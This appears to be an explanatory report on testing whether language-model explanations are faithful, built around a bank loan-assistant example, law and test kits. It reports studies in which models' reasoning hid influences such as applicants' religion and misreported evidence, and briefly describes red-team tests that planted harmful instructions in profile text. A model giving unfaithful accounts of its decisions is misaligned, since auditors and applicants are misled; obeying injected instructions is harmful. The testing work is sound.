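# Testing the explainability of generative AI models alongside safety and fairness

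## What an explainability test of a language model measures

Explainability testing checks whether the explanation people receive for an AI system's output is usable and accurately describes why the system produced it. Developers, regulators and outside auditors carry it out alongside tests of safety (whether the system produces harmful output), fairness (whether it treats groups of people differently without good reason) and robustness (whether it keeps working when its inputs change). Many of its methods were developed for fairly small statistical models, such as those that score credit applications, and testers now have to apply them to language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants.

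*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function from one text sequence to another. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one at random, favoring more probable tokens, and adds it to the text. This draw is called sampling, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Because of sampling, the same prompt (the input text, including any instructions) can yield different answers.

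### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. Explainability is the extent to which someone can give the reasons for a model's outputs to a person who needs them, and interpretability is the extent to which people can understand the model's internal workings. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, links explainability to why a model recommended accepting a credit application and interpretability to how it reached that recommendation. With a small decision tree, a reader can answer both questions by following the if-then branches to the result. A language model with billions of parameters has no path that people can read this way, so the explanation has to come from somewhere else. *Managing explanations* also treats explainability as a matter of degree,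 so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may well conclude "yes, to a certain extent".

Definitions of explainability and interpretability vary. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, reverses the two questions, with explainability answering "how" and interpretability answering "why". (NIST is revising the framework.) Other writers use the words as synonyms. Anyone choosing a test to meet an "interpretability" requirement in a contract or test kit therefore needs to check how the term is defined there. NIST's third term, transparency, concerns what happened, and means how much information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it. A bank can be quite transparent about using a language model, and about which one, without knowing why the model turned down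 a particular customer.

### Five kinds of explanation for one loan application

A bank might use an assistant built on a language model to review loan applications, each made up of a form, a covering letter and some bank statements. The assistant recommends "approve" or "refer", where "refer" sends the file to a human loan officer, and writes a short reason. An auditor who wants to know why the assistant recommended "refer" for one application may receive any of the following.

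- Attribution scores give each word or passage of the application a number for how much it contributed to the recommendation.
- A self-explanation is the reason that the model gives in words, on request, for its own answer.
- A reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, is the text that the model writes while working towards the recommendation.
- Citations point to the passages, in the application or in the bank's lending policy, that are supposed to support the answer.
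- Findings from inside the model describe which internal features or computations made a difference to the output.

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on all of these. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), researchers introduced reasoning traces mainly to make models more accurate on problems with several steps. People can also read a trace as an account of the model's decision, but this is a by-product, and the original purpose does not guarantee that the account is right.

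### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

Suppose the assistant writes, "Refer. Debt payments take up 41% of the applicant's monthly income, which leaves little room for a further loan." The figure is correct, and a loan officer would find the reason sensible. Now suppose somebody deletes the line in the covering letter where the applicant mentions volunteering at a mosque. The debt figure is unchanged, but the assistant now recommends "approve" every time. The line about the mosque changed the recommendation, and the assistant's written reason didn't mention it.

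That reason is plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, but it is not faithful, because it does not match what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept conflating these two properties and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because it gives the judge unwarranted confidence.

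Their argument implies that testers cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness by asking people to rate it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. It also implies that testers cannot score an explanation against the correct answer to the task, because a faithful explanation of a wrong decision has to report the bad reasoning as it was.

Tests can also measure whether explanations help people do their jobs, a property that Sun calls utility. This is worth measuring for its own sake, but a good result doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words,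 and their performance improves, although every highlight is false by design.

Papers differ on how closely plausibility and faithfulness are related in practice. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that current training favours plausibility because it rewards models for text that resembles human reasoning. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), however, reports a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness scores on two sets of language tasks, with another language model judging plausibility. The sample was small, and the paper urges caution. Even a firm correlation would only help the bank choose between models. It would not show whether the sentence about the 41% was the real reason in this applicant's case.

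The word "faithfulness" can also mislead, because it has two meanings. In research on hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things with confidence, it often means fidelity to the input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that many researchers confuse this with faithfulness to the model's own decision process. The loan assistant's reason would be faithful in the first sense, since the 41% is in the file, but not in the second. A vendor who reports high "faithfulness" may have measured only whether the figures in an answer match the documents.

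An explanation probably can't be completely faithful, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want testers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

### What the test has to compare

An ordinary test of a language model has few parts. The benchmark tests in *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), consist of a dataset, a metric and an evaluator that does the scoring, plus a threshold, which IMDA likens to a passing mark. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has much the same structure, with datasets, "solvers" that put the items to the model, and scorers.

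To test the loan assistant for fairness, the bank could prepare 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Software would send them to the assistant and count the pairs that receive different recommendations, and the bank would compare their share with a limit set beforehand, say 1%. To test for safety, the bank could send prompts that ask for help hiding debts from a lender, have a second language model mark each reply as acceptable or not, and set a limit on the share of unacceptable replies. Scoring either test requires the prompts, the outputs and a standard for judging them, but no information about how the assistant arrived at its answers.

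An explainability test keeps these parts and adds an explanation, which the scorer must compare with the real cause of the output. The output does not show that cause, since the word "refer" looks the same whether the debt ratio or the mosque led to it. Agarwal and colleagues describe this problem as a lack of ground-truth explanations, meaning explanations already known to be correct. The tester has to find the cause separately, usually by changing the input and watching the output, or by examining the model's internal activity. Sun therefore describes every existing measure of faithfulness as a proxy that rests on its own assumptions, and found that training a model to do better on one measure did not reliably improve its results on others.

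*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) makes the comparison exact by defining faithfulness in terms of the difference between the concepts that an explanation implies were influential and the concepts that truly were. If the loan assistant's explanation implies that only the debt ratio mattered, but experiments show that both the debt ratio and the mention of the mosque moved the recommendation, the explanation is incomplete. If it cites length of employment, but changing that item never moves the recommendation, the explanation contains a false claim. Matton found such faults in real models, whose explanations hid the influence of social bias on one task and misreported which evidence had affected their answers to medical questions.

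*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested a close real counterpart of the loan assistant. The researchers gave seven models from 2025 the role of loan officer and 2,500 synthetic applications. For each suspected factor, a language model wrote two versions of an application, one that emphasized the factor and one that played it down or removed it. The researchers then checked whether decisions flipped more often in one direction than the other, by more than chance would allow, and whether the model's reasoning cited the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair, adding a single sentence about religion changed the decision. The reasoning described the same debt-to-income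 ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

The first half of that procedure is a fairness test. Reading the reasoning in the flipped cases makes it a test of explainability too, and the two halves can give different results. All seven models had at least one unmentioned influence on their loan decisions, but applicants' demographics appeared far more often in the reasoning of Grok 4.1 Fast than in that of the others. Mentioning demographics more often did not make its decisions fairer. The scoring rule also counts a dismissal as a mention, which is a gap that matters to an auditor. If a trace describes an applicant's background as "irrelevant to financial underwriting" and the decision changes with that background anyway, the trace is false but isn't counted as hiding an influence.

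All this takes far more work than scoring the text of an explanation by itself. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns outside evaluators that deciding to automate a test creates pressure to measure what a machine can easily score, at the expense of what the tester wanted to know. Explainability tests are highly vulnerable to this pressure because software can easily check whether a reason is fluent, whether it has the required length and whether its figures appear in the file.

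### Why methods built for classifiers do not carry over

A conventional credit model takes a fixed list of perhaps twenty inputs, such as income and years in employment, and returns one score. Established methods can divide that score among the inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an insurance example in which a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. SHAP, the method behind such figures, is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which defines an input's contribution as its average effect across all combinations of the other inputs.

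Twenty inputs allow about a million combinations. A loan application of 2,000 tokens allows 2 to the power of 2,000, a number with 603 digits, so any method has to sample combinations or group tokens together. Individual tokens also mean little on their own. In a fact-checking example from Sun, the useful information is that "the most populous county in the USA" in one passage matches "Los Angeles County" in another, and separate scores for "USA" and "California" do not capture this match. Deleting tokens to test their effect may also leave text unlike anything the model normally receives, and the output may change for that reason alone.

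The output is also harder to explain than a credit score, which is a single number. The assistant's recommendation and reason might run to 60 tokens, each with 2,000 attribution scores, or 120,000 scores in all, so the tester has to decide which part of the answer needs explaining. If the assistant writes its reason first, the reason becomes part of the text from which the model computes "refer" and may have influenced that recommendation, whereas a reason written afterwards cannot have caused it.

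Agarwal and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to use methods that trace an output back through the model's internal calculations on the large commercial models, because of their size and because their makers keep them closed. Publishing a model's weights gives testers access to it, but its size is still an obstacle.

A model's outputs also vary between runs. Evaluators can lower the temperature setting, which governs randomness, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. If the loan assistant changes its recommendation on 5% of reruns of an unchanged application, and removing the line about the mosque also changes 5% of recommendations, the tester has found no effect from that line. The network advises running several trials of each item.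 Arcuschin and colleagues instead took one response to each version and relied on a large number of applications. They reasoned that chance flips should fall equally in both directions, so a clear excess in one direction across many applications points to the factor itself. This works for finding a pattern across thousands of applications, but explaining a single applicant's decision requires repeated runs.

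## Deciding what must be explained, to whom, and with what access

Before testing the loan assistant, an assessor has to know who the explanation is for, because an applicant, a loan officer and a regulator can need different answers about the same recommendation. Law and supervisory guidance determine some of what those answers must contain. Which answers the assessor can check depends on their access to the model.

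### Whose question is it?

Suppose a loan officer has denied a loan to the applicant who volunteers at a mosque, after reading the assistant's explanation that debt payments take up 41% of her income.

The applicant will want to know what she could change. For laypeople, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest counterfactual statements, for example that the bank would have approved a mortgage if the customer's average debt had been 15% lower. A language model can write a sentence like that about any application, whether or not it is true, but a tester can check it by lowering the debt figure in the file, running the application 20 times and counting the approvals. Even a true statement can mislead, because an applicant who hears only about her debt has no reason to suspect discrimination, although deleting the line about the mosque would also have produced "approve". A tester acting for applicants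 should therefore look for other changes that flip the recommendation, starting with changes to characteristics that discrimination law protects.

The loan officer has perhaps ten minutes to spend on the file. An explanation helps the officer if it shows what to check, such as the bank statements behind the 41%, and makes a bad recommendation easier to spot. A full account of the model's behavior would not help the officer.

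The bank's internal validator, an employee who checks models but did not build them, is less interested in any single applicant and mostly needs global explanations, which describe patterns in a model's behavior as a whole. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish these from local explanations, which identify the inputs behind one output. The validator might test whether debt, income and repayment history drive the assistant's recommendations, and whether its written reasons mention any other factor that does. This test requires thousands of applications.

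An external auditor has to decide whether to believe the validator, and so must be able to repeat the validator's work. This requires the exact model version, the bank's instructions to the model, the logs, and the freedom to choose new test cases. If the vendor has replaced the model since the validator tested it, the auditor is examining a different system.

A regulator wants to know whether the bank has the assistant under control. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, examined explainability more closely where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. It wanted to understand what drove an application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions. For the loan assistant, the regulator therefore needs to see the validator's evidence, including the cases where the written reasons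 turned out to be wrong.

One document will rarely serve all these people. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the view that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so an explanation complete enough for the validator will probably be too complex for the applicant to follow. They suggest that supervisors may need to require several explanation methods, chosen to suit the different recipients.

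### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with explanations of high-risk systems. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to make it transparent enough for the deployer, here the bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output. Article 14(4)(c) requires that the people who oversee the system, such as the loan officer, be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to have the deployer explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

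None of these articles specifies a test or a passing mark. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but they are late. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the delay as one reason for the changes.

The loan assistant very probably counts as high-risk, because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), under draft guidelines from the European Commission the bank would not avoid this classification by arguing that the assistant only prepares files for a human. Pointing an officer to relevant data could count as preparatory work, but "refer" is a specific recommendation, which under the draft plays a "decisive role".

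The Omnibus moved the start of the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for high-risk systems that serve as safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The amended wording postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14 (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lawyer would need to judge whether an applicant can use Article 86 before December 2027. For private companies, the Act will cover systems already in service when the requirements start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that later replaces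 the model inside its assistant will therefore need to check whether the replacement counts as a significant design change.

Applicants already have another right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The main ruling on what this means is Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union summarized in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain sociodemographic data equally, and it disclosed a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

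The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. A complex system does not excuse the company from this duty. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither handing over an algorithm nor describing every step would be enough. It could be suitable to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

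The phrase "actually applied" is important for a tester because it in effect requires a faithful reason, not just a plausible one. The Court did not lay down a method for checking this. In the Austrian case, the disclosed score visibly contradicted the refusal, but a fluent reason from a language model may contradict nothing in the file. The suggestion about changes in the data also has the weakness described above, since a bank can choose which true counterfactual to send.

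This right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so whether it applies depends on the loan officer's part in the decision. The same court held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The right may therefore apply even when an officer signs off on the assistant's recommendation. The assessor should find out how often officers depart from these recommendations.

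### Why bank model rules fit language models badly

Banks also answer to supervisors for how they manage model risk, the risk of loss or harm from wrong or misused models. *Managing explanations*, a paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues published in September 2025 by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, reviews guidelines from five countries. It finds that explainability is implicit throughout many of them but never mentioned. Under many of the guidelines, boards should understand the models well enough to challenge them. Developers must document a model's theory, assumptions and limitations, and independent validators must judge whether it is conceptually sound.

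A bank that rents a language model can do little of this, because it does not know what data the vendor trained the model on, and the vendor may refuse to explain how the model works. A model change normally triggers a formal process, but it is unclear what counts as a change when a system updates automatically as new data arrive. In a UK survey that the paper cites, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. US supervisory guidance from 2011 let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis for purchased models, varying the inputs and watching the outputs. By contrast, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it.

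Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that the guidelines make explainability most important for the models that lack it. Banks must rate each model's risk, and a complex model in an important role will get a high rating, which brings stricter requirements.

They propose that supervisors set explainability standards according to how risky a use is, and have developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. If a complex model performs clearly and significantly better but falls somewhat short of the standard, a supervisor could allow it with safeguards. These might include frequent tests of whether its outputs stay consistent, human oversight, "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme situations, and readiness to withdraw it quickly.

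These safeguards are a sensible way to limit damage, but they do not replace an explanation. An assistant that marks down every applicant who mentions a mosque will pass a consistency test, because the test only measures whether it gives the same answer each time.

### US guidance and NIST's list of techniques

In April 2026 the main US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is *Model Risk Management* (2026). It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving", and it is not enforceable even for the models it covers. The OCC also withdrew a 2021 handbook that, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, had called for judging whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use.

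On November 4, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly for generative and agentic systems. The framework explicitly covers credit decisions and, following a recent executive order, uses the term "super intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence. Examiners may expect more independent validation and closer human oversight where a failure would have worse consequences. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that explainability is one of several factors a bank could consider when rating a use's risk, and that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September, and that state agencies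 supervise about 79% of US banks.

The firmer US requirement comes from consumer law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons, and the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor really considered or scored. Like the European ruling, this requires explanations to be faithful, whether a model or a person did the scoring.

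For methods, a US assessor can turn to NIST's risk management framework, which is voluntary. Its Measure 2.9 asks organizations to explain, validate and document their models and to interpret outputs in context. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), also known as AI 600-1, suggests five techniques for doing this with generative models:

- analysis of embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words or passages
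- counterfactual prompts, which change one thing in the input
- gradient-based attributions, which use the model's internal calculations to estimate how sensitive an output is to each part of the input
- model compression or surrogate models, where a simpler model imitates the large one and people study the simpler one
- occlusion or term reduction, which hides or removes parts of the input

NIST asks organizations to apply such techniques and document the results. It sets no threshold for a good result and does not say how to check whether a technique explains the model correctly. A bank could run occlusion on ten applications, file the charts and reasonably say it had followed the suggestion. The same question of what a completed check proves applies to Singapore's and Japan's frameworks and other test kits.

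### Is the standard for human decisions enough?

Some lawyers think that demands for explanations of AI decisions go too far. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the US law firm Debevoise, separates five things people may mean by "explainability". Process explainability covers the steps taken and who took them. Design explainability covers the model's purpose and features, and data explainability covers the data behind it. Rationale explainability identifies the main factors in a decision. Model explainability requires understanding the inner mechanisms that produced the output.

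Debevoise argues that nobody can offer the last of these for human decisions either. A loan officer who refuses an application may not know how much her general view of the economy influenced her, or exactly why she doubted that the applicant's side income would last. She is legally required to give only the main reasons. Debevoise concludes that a comparable level of explanation is already achievable for most decisions made with generative AI.

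Much of this is persuasive. A refused applicant has no use for a description of a neural network, and for low-stakes work a record of the process is enough. The difficulty is with the rationale. Debevoise concedes that when someone asks a language model for its reasons, the answer "almost certainly won't be accurate". Its example of an AI tool that scores résumés assumes that the tool could identify the two factors that weighed most heavily, but with a language model that assumption needs testing. Its mortgage example involves a conventional scoring model, which is much easier to analyze. A bank could record every prompt, model version and signature in the loan process and still not know that the line about the mosque changed the recommendation.

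The comparison with people also supports asking more of the assistant. In an afternoon, a tester can show a language model the same file 500 times with one line changed and no memory of the previous attempts, which is impossible with a loan officer. A fault in the assistant can also affect every application the bank receives, while one officer's prejudice affects only the files she handles. It seems reasonable to accept an explanation as short as a human officer's but to require much better evidence that it is true.

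### What the assessor can see

How good that evidence can be depends on access. The table gives the least access that each kind of test needs.

| Kind of test | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| Change one item in the application and compare recommendations and written reasons | Outputs only, with repeated runs |
| Check whether cited passages support the answer | Outputs only, plus the cited documents |
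| See whether explanations help people predict the assistant's other recommendations | Outputs only |
| Compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right | Outputs only, plus the correct answers |
| Measure how far a passage shifts the probability of "refer" when the recommendation stays the same | Token probabilities |
| Check whether the reasoning mentions something that changed the recommendation | Raw reasoning traces |
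| Shorten or edit the reasoning and see whether the recommendation changes | Raw reasoning traces, plus a way to feed edited ones back in |
| Attribute an output to parts of the input using gradients | Weights |
| Find or alter features inside the model and observe the effect | Weights and internal activations |

Access to token probabilities mainly saves work. Suppose the line about the mosque raises the probability of "refer" from 55% to 60%. If the recommendation is the first word of the answer, a tester who can see the probabilities needs only one run with the line and one without it. A tester who sees only the words needs about 1,500 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Access saves less work if the assistant writes its reasoning first, because the tester then has to sample many runs anyway. Some commercial services do not return these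 probabilities.

Raw reasoning traces are often unavailable too. OpenAI has shown users summaries instead since it announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), where it cited competitive advantage as one reason for withholding the traces. Google and Anthropic also moved to summaries in 2025, with Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, although Anthropic offered full traces to some customers by arrangement. People who run a model with published weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, can read its full traces.

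An assessor should get the vendor to state in writing whether the displayed "reasoning" is the raw trace or a summary. If a summary of the loan assistant's reasoning doesn't mention religion, the tester cannot tell whether the raw trace mentioned it. The tester can ask the model to reason step by step in its visible answer and read that text in full, but it may differ from the hidden trace.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. They write that black-box testing can miss failures the auditor did not think to test for, and that explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable. White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently, examine the model's internal workings and fine-tune it (train it further) to see what it can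 do. They also ask for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. To address developers' concerns about leaks, they suggest that auditors could work through controlled interfaces or on secure premises, under legal agreements, without taking a copy of the weights.

For explainability, their argument is strongest when an assessor wants to confirm that an explanation is complete. Outputs alone can show that one is incomplete, as they did when somebody deleted the line about the mosque. But a hundred such tests that find nothing can't rule out influences that nobody tested. White-box access gives the assessor another way to look for those influences, though it doesn't guarantee finding them either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that even when a model's weights are public, its future behavior and limitations remain hard to assess.

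A bank can provide a good deal of outside-the-box access without the vendor, because it holds its instructions to the assistant, the lending policy the assistant reads, the logs and the officers' final decisions. It can also negotiate for a fixed model version that stays available until the audit ends.

Two leading developers have recently given some outsiders much more access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo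 Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a defined scope. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A bank that rents one of these models does not get the same access, and a general report on the model will not show why the bank's assistant referred a particular applicant. The publication terms are still a useful precedent for the bank's own audit contract. Before work starts, the auditor and the bank should agree on who may redact the report and on what grounds, how long anyone may delay it, and whether the published version will mark redactions.

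## What existing test kits check

An assessor choosing tests for the loan assistant will probably look first for a ready-made test kit, which is software or a written framework that runs or organizes several kinds of test on an AI system. Several kits list explainability alongside safety, fairness and robustness, but they check these in different ways. They may use technical tests, which run the model and return a measured value, or process checks, which confirm that an organization has documents showing it followed a procedure. With some kits, a bank can complete the explainability section using process checks alone, without running the assistant.

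### AI Verify: one measured test, for traditional AI only

The early version of Singapore's AI Verify had technical tests for explainability, fairness and robustness. IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission launched it as a pilot in May 2022 and released the code in June 2023, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. It worked with supervised learning models, which learn from labeled examples to sort cases into categories or predict a number. It could have tested a conventional credit model with twenty inputs, but not the loan assistant, because the toolkit "cannot test generative AI/LLMs", according to its primer, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*.

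In May 2025 the foundation extended the written framework to generative AI. The framework has 11 principles, each divided into outcomes, the processes for reaching them, and the evidence a company should hold. For each process, the company answers yes, no or not applicable, and can add details.

AI Verify has two explainability checks. For check 2.1.1, which applies only to traditional AI, the company uses technical tools to measure how much each feature (each input to the model) contributed to the result. The values those tools return are the evidence. Check 2.2.1 covers both traditional and generative AI, and is the only explainability check that applies to a language model. For this check, the company should show that it prefers models that can better explain their output, or that people can interpret by default, such as decision trees. If it picks a less explainable model, it should document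 its rationale, risk assessment and trade-offs.

The bank could pass 2.2.1 with a four-page memo. The memo might say that a language model reads covering letters better than a decision tree, that the team considered the risk of unexplained refusals, and that a loan officer reviews every referral. All of this could be true and sensible, but the bank could write the same memo whether or not the line about the mosque changes the assistant's recommendations.

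Under Check 2.2.1, companies should also apply explainability techniques, such as counterfactual prompts and word clouds, as part of continuous improvement. A word cloud only shows which words are frequent. A counterfactual prompt, such as running the application again without the line about the mosque, is much more useful. However, the evidence listed for the check covers only the rationale, risk assessment and trade-offs, so a company need not show any results from these techniques. An assessor working with AI Verify can fix this by asking for the prompts, the outputs and the number of runs.

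The framework's example of a model that can better explain its output is a foundation model with open weights. Open weights make more tests possible, but if the bank chooses an open-weight model and doesn't test it, the bank has followed the framework's stated preference and still has no explanation for any of the model's recommendations.

### How safety is treated in the same framework

Check 4.1.1, under safety, is a technical test for generative AI. The company chooses benchmarks that suit its use, prepares prompts that could draw out toxic or otherwise harmful output, and documents its instructions to red-teamers, who attack the system to find its failures. It runs the tests at several points, especially before deployment, and the people responsible for the system decide whether the scores are acceptable. The evidence is again a set of values measured with tools such as Project Moonshot.

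Of the 106 checks counted on the foundation's website, 17 are under the safety principle, 6 under fairness and 1 under explainability. These figures appear to be for generative AI, because the counts for explainability and reproducibility leave out the checks that apply only to traditional AI.

The ratio of 17 to 1 somewhat overstates the difference, because 16 of the safety checks require documents, such as supplier contracts and plans for handling incidents, although a few of those documents are records of testing. The more important difference is that one safety check requires a company to produce test scores from its language model, while no explainability check does.

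The reason AI Verify gives is that it may not be possible to explain how a black-box model generated a particular output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it. Companies may then need other measures, such as accountability and transparent communication. The framework encourages users to refine the processes, metrics and thresholds as better methods become available. In an outcome about tracing outputs to their source, it describes mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, as "still nascent".

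This is a sound reason not to demand complete explanations, but a weaker reason to have no technical test at all. A tester can show that an explanation is wrong or incomplete without being able to supply the right one, as Arcuschin and colleagues did for loan decisions using only the models' answers. The framework already recommends counterfactual prompts, so adding their results to the required evidence would turn that recommendation into a measured check.

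Some checks under other principles also concern explanations. For check 1.1.4, under transparency, companies tell people which factors led to a decision that an AI system made or materially influenced. As evidence, they submit proof that they told people, and the example given is "You are being shown this product because you bought this item." The bank could submit its refusal letters citing the 41% debt ratio, and they would count whether or not the ratio affected the assistant.

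Two checks under reproducibility are more helpful to a tester. Under check 3.4.1, the company logs the model's inputs and outputs, and whether a human accepted each recommendation, so an auditor can rerun real cases and see how often loan officers disagree with the assistant. Under check 3.6.1, the company runs the same input several times and compares the outputs to measure how often recommendations change by chance. A completed AI Verify file may therefore contain much of the data needed for an explainability test, even though it contains no result from one.

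### Project Moonshot and the Starter Kit

Project Moonshot is the AI Verify Foundation's open-source toolkit for testing language models and the applications built on them. IMDA's Starter Kit of January 2026, a set of voluntary guidelines, describes tests that will become available in Moonshot over time. It covers five risks:

- hallucination and inaccuracy
- bias in decision making
- undesirable content
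- data leakage
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which try to override an application's safeguards

The kit does not test explainability, but parts of it come close, and a vendor might offer them as explainability tests. The hallucination tests check whether answers are grounded in sources such as company policies, so they could confirm that the 41% is in the applicant's file. The bias tests include changing a selected attribute and comparing the decisions, but they do not include reading the assistant's stated reasons when the decision changes.

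"Component testing" is the easiest part to mistake for explainability, because IMDA describes it as examining the inner workings of the application. It tests components such as the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the input and output filters, and the document retrieval system. These tests could show that the loan assistant was using last year's lending policy, but not why the model recommended "refer" when given the correct one.

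IMDA set out to consolidate emerging practice, drawing on a pilot in which more than 30 companies helped test real applications and on feedback from more than 60 companies. A kit based on current practice will tend to omit tests that few companies run yet, which may be why this one leaves out explainability.

IMDA recommends no standard benchmark for bias or data leakage, because both depend too much on the application. Instead, it gives guidance on designing custom tests. The same approach would work for explainability, so the difficulty of writing one standard test for every application does not seem a sufficient reason to leave explainability out. For example, IMDA could advise a bank to list the factors its assistant cites, remove each one from a sample of customer applications, and count how often the recommendation changes.

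### JobStreet: testing an application that writes explanations

One application tested in Singapore in 2026, a feature inside job advertisements on the SEEK group's site JobStreet, produces explanations as its main output. When a candidate with a validated profile opens an advertisement, the feature compares the profile with the job's requirements and writes a personal explanation of how well the candidate fits, with advice on how to stand out. It combines conventional machine learning with language models.

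AIDX Tech, a company that tests AI systems, examined the feature using invented candidates and real advertisements. It tested for hallucination, undesirable content (including data leakage), vulnerability to adversarial prompts and bias, but did not test explainability.

To test for hallucination, AIDX broke each explanation into separate claims and scored it by the share of claims that the candidate's data supported. AIDX also reworded profiles without changing their substance, and had a language model judge whether the explanations stayed similar. This part of the work used 100 candidates and 900 reworded profiles.

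To test for bias, AIDX copied profiles, changed an attribute and had a language model measure how much the new explanation differed from the original. It used about 5,000 profiles covering race, gender and sexuality, language, workplace prestige and education. To test for undesirable content and resistance to attack, it hid harmful instructions in the candidates' profile text and had a language model score, from 1 to 5, how closely the feature followed them.

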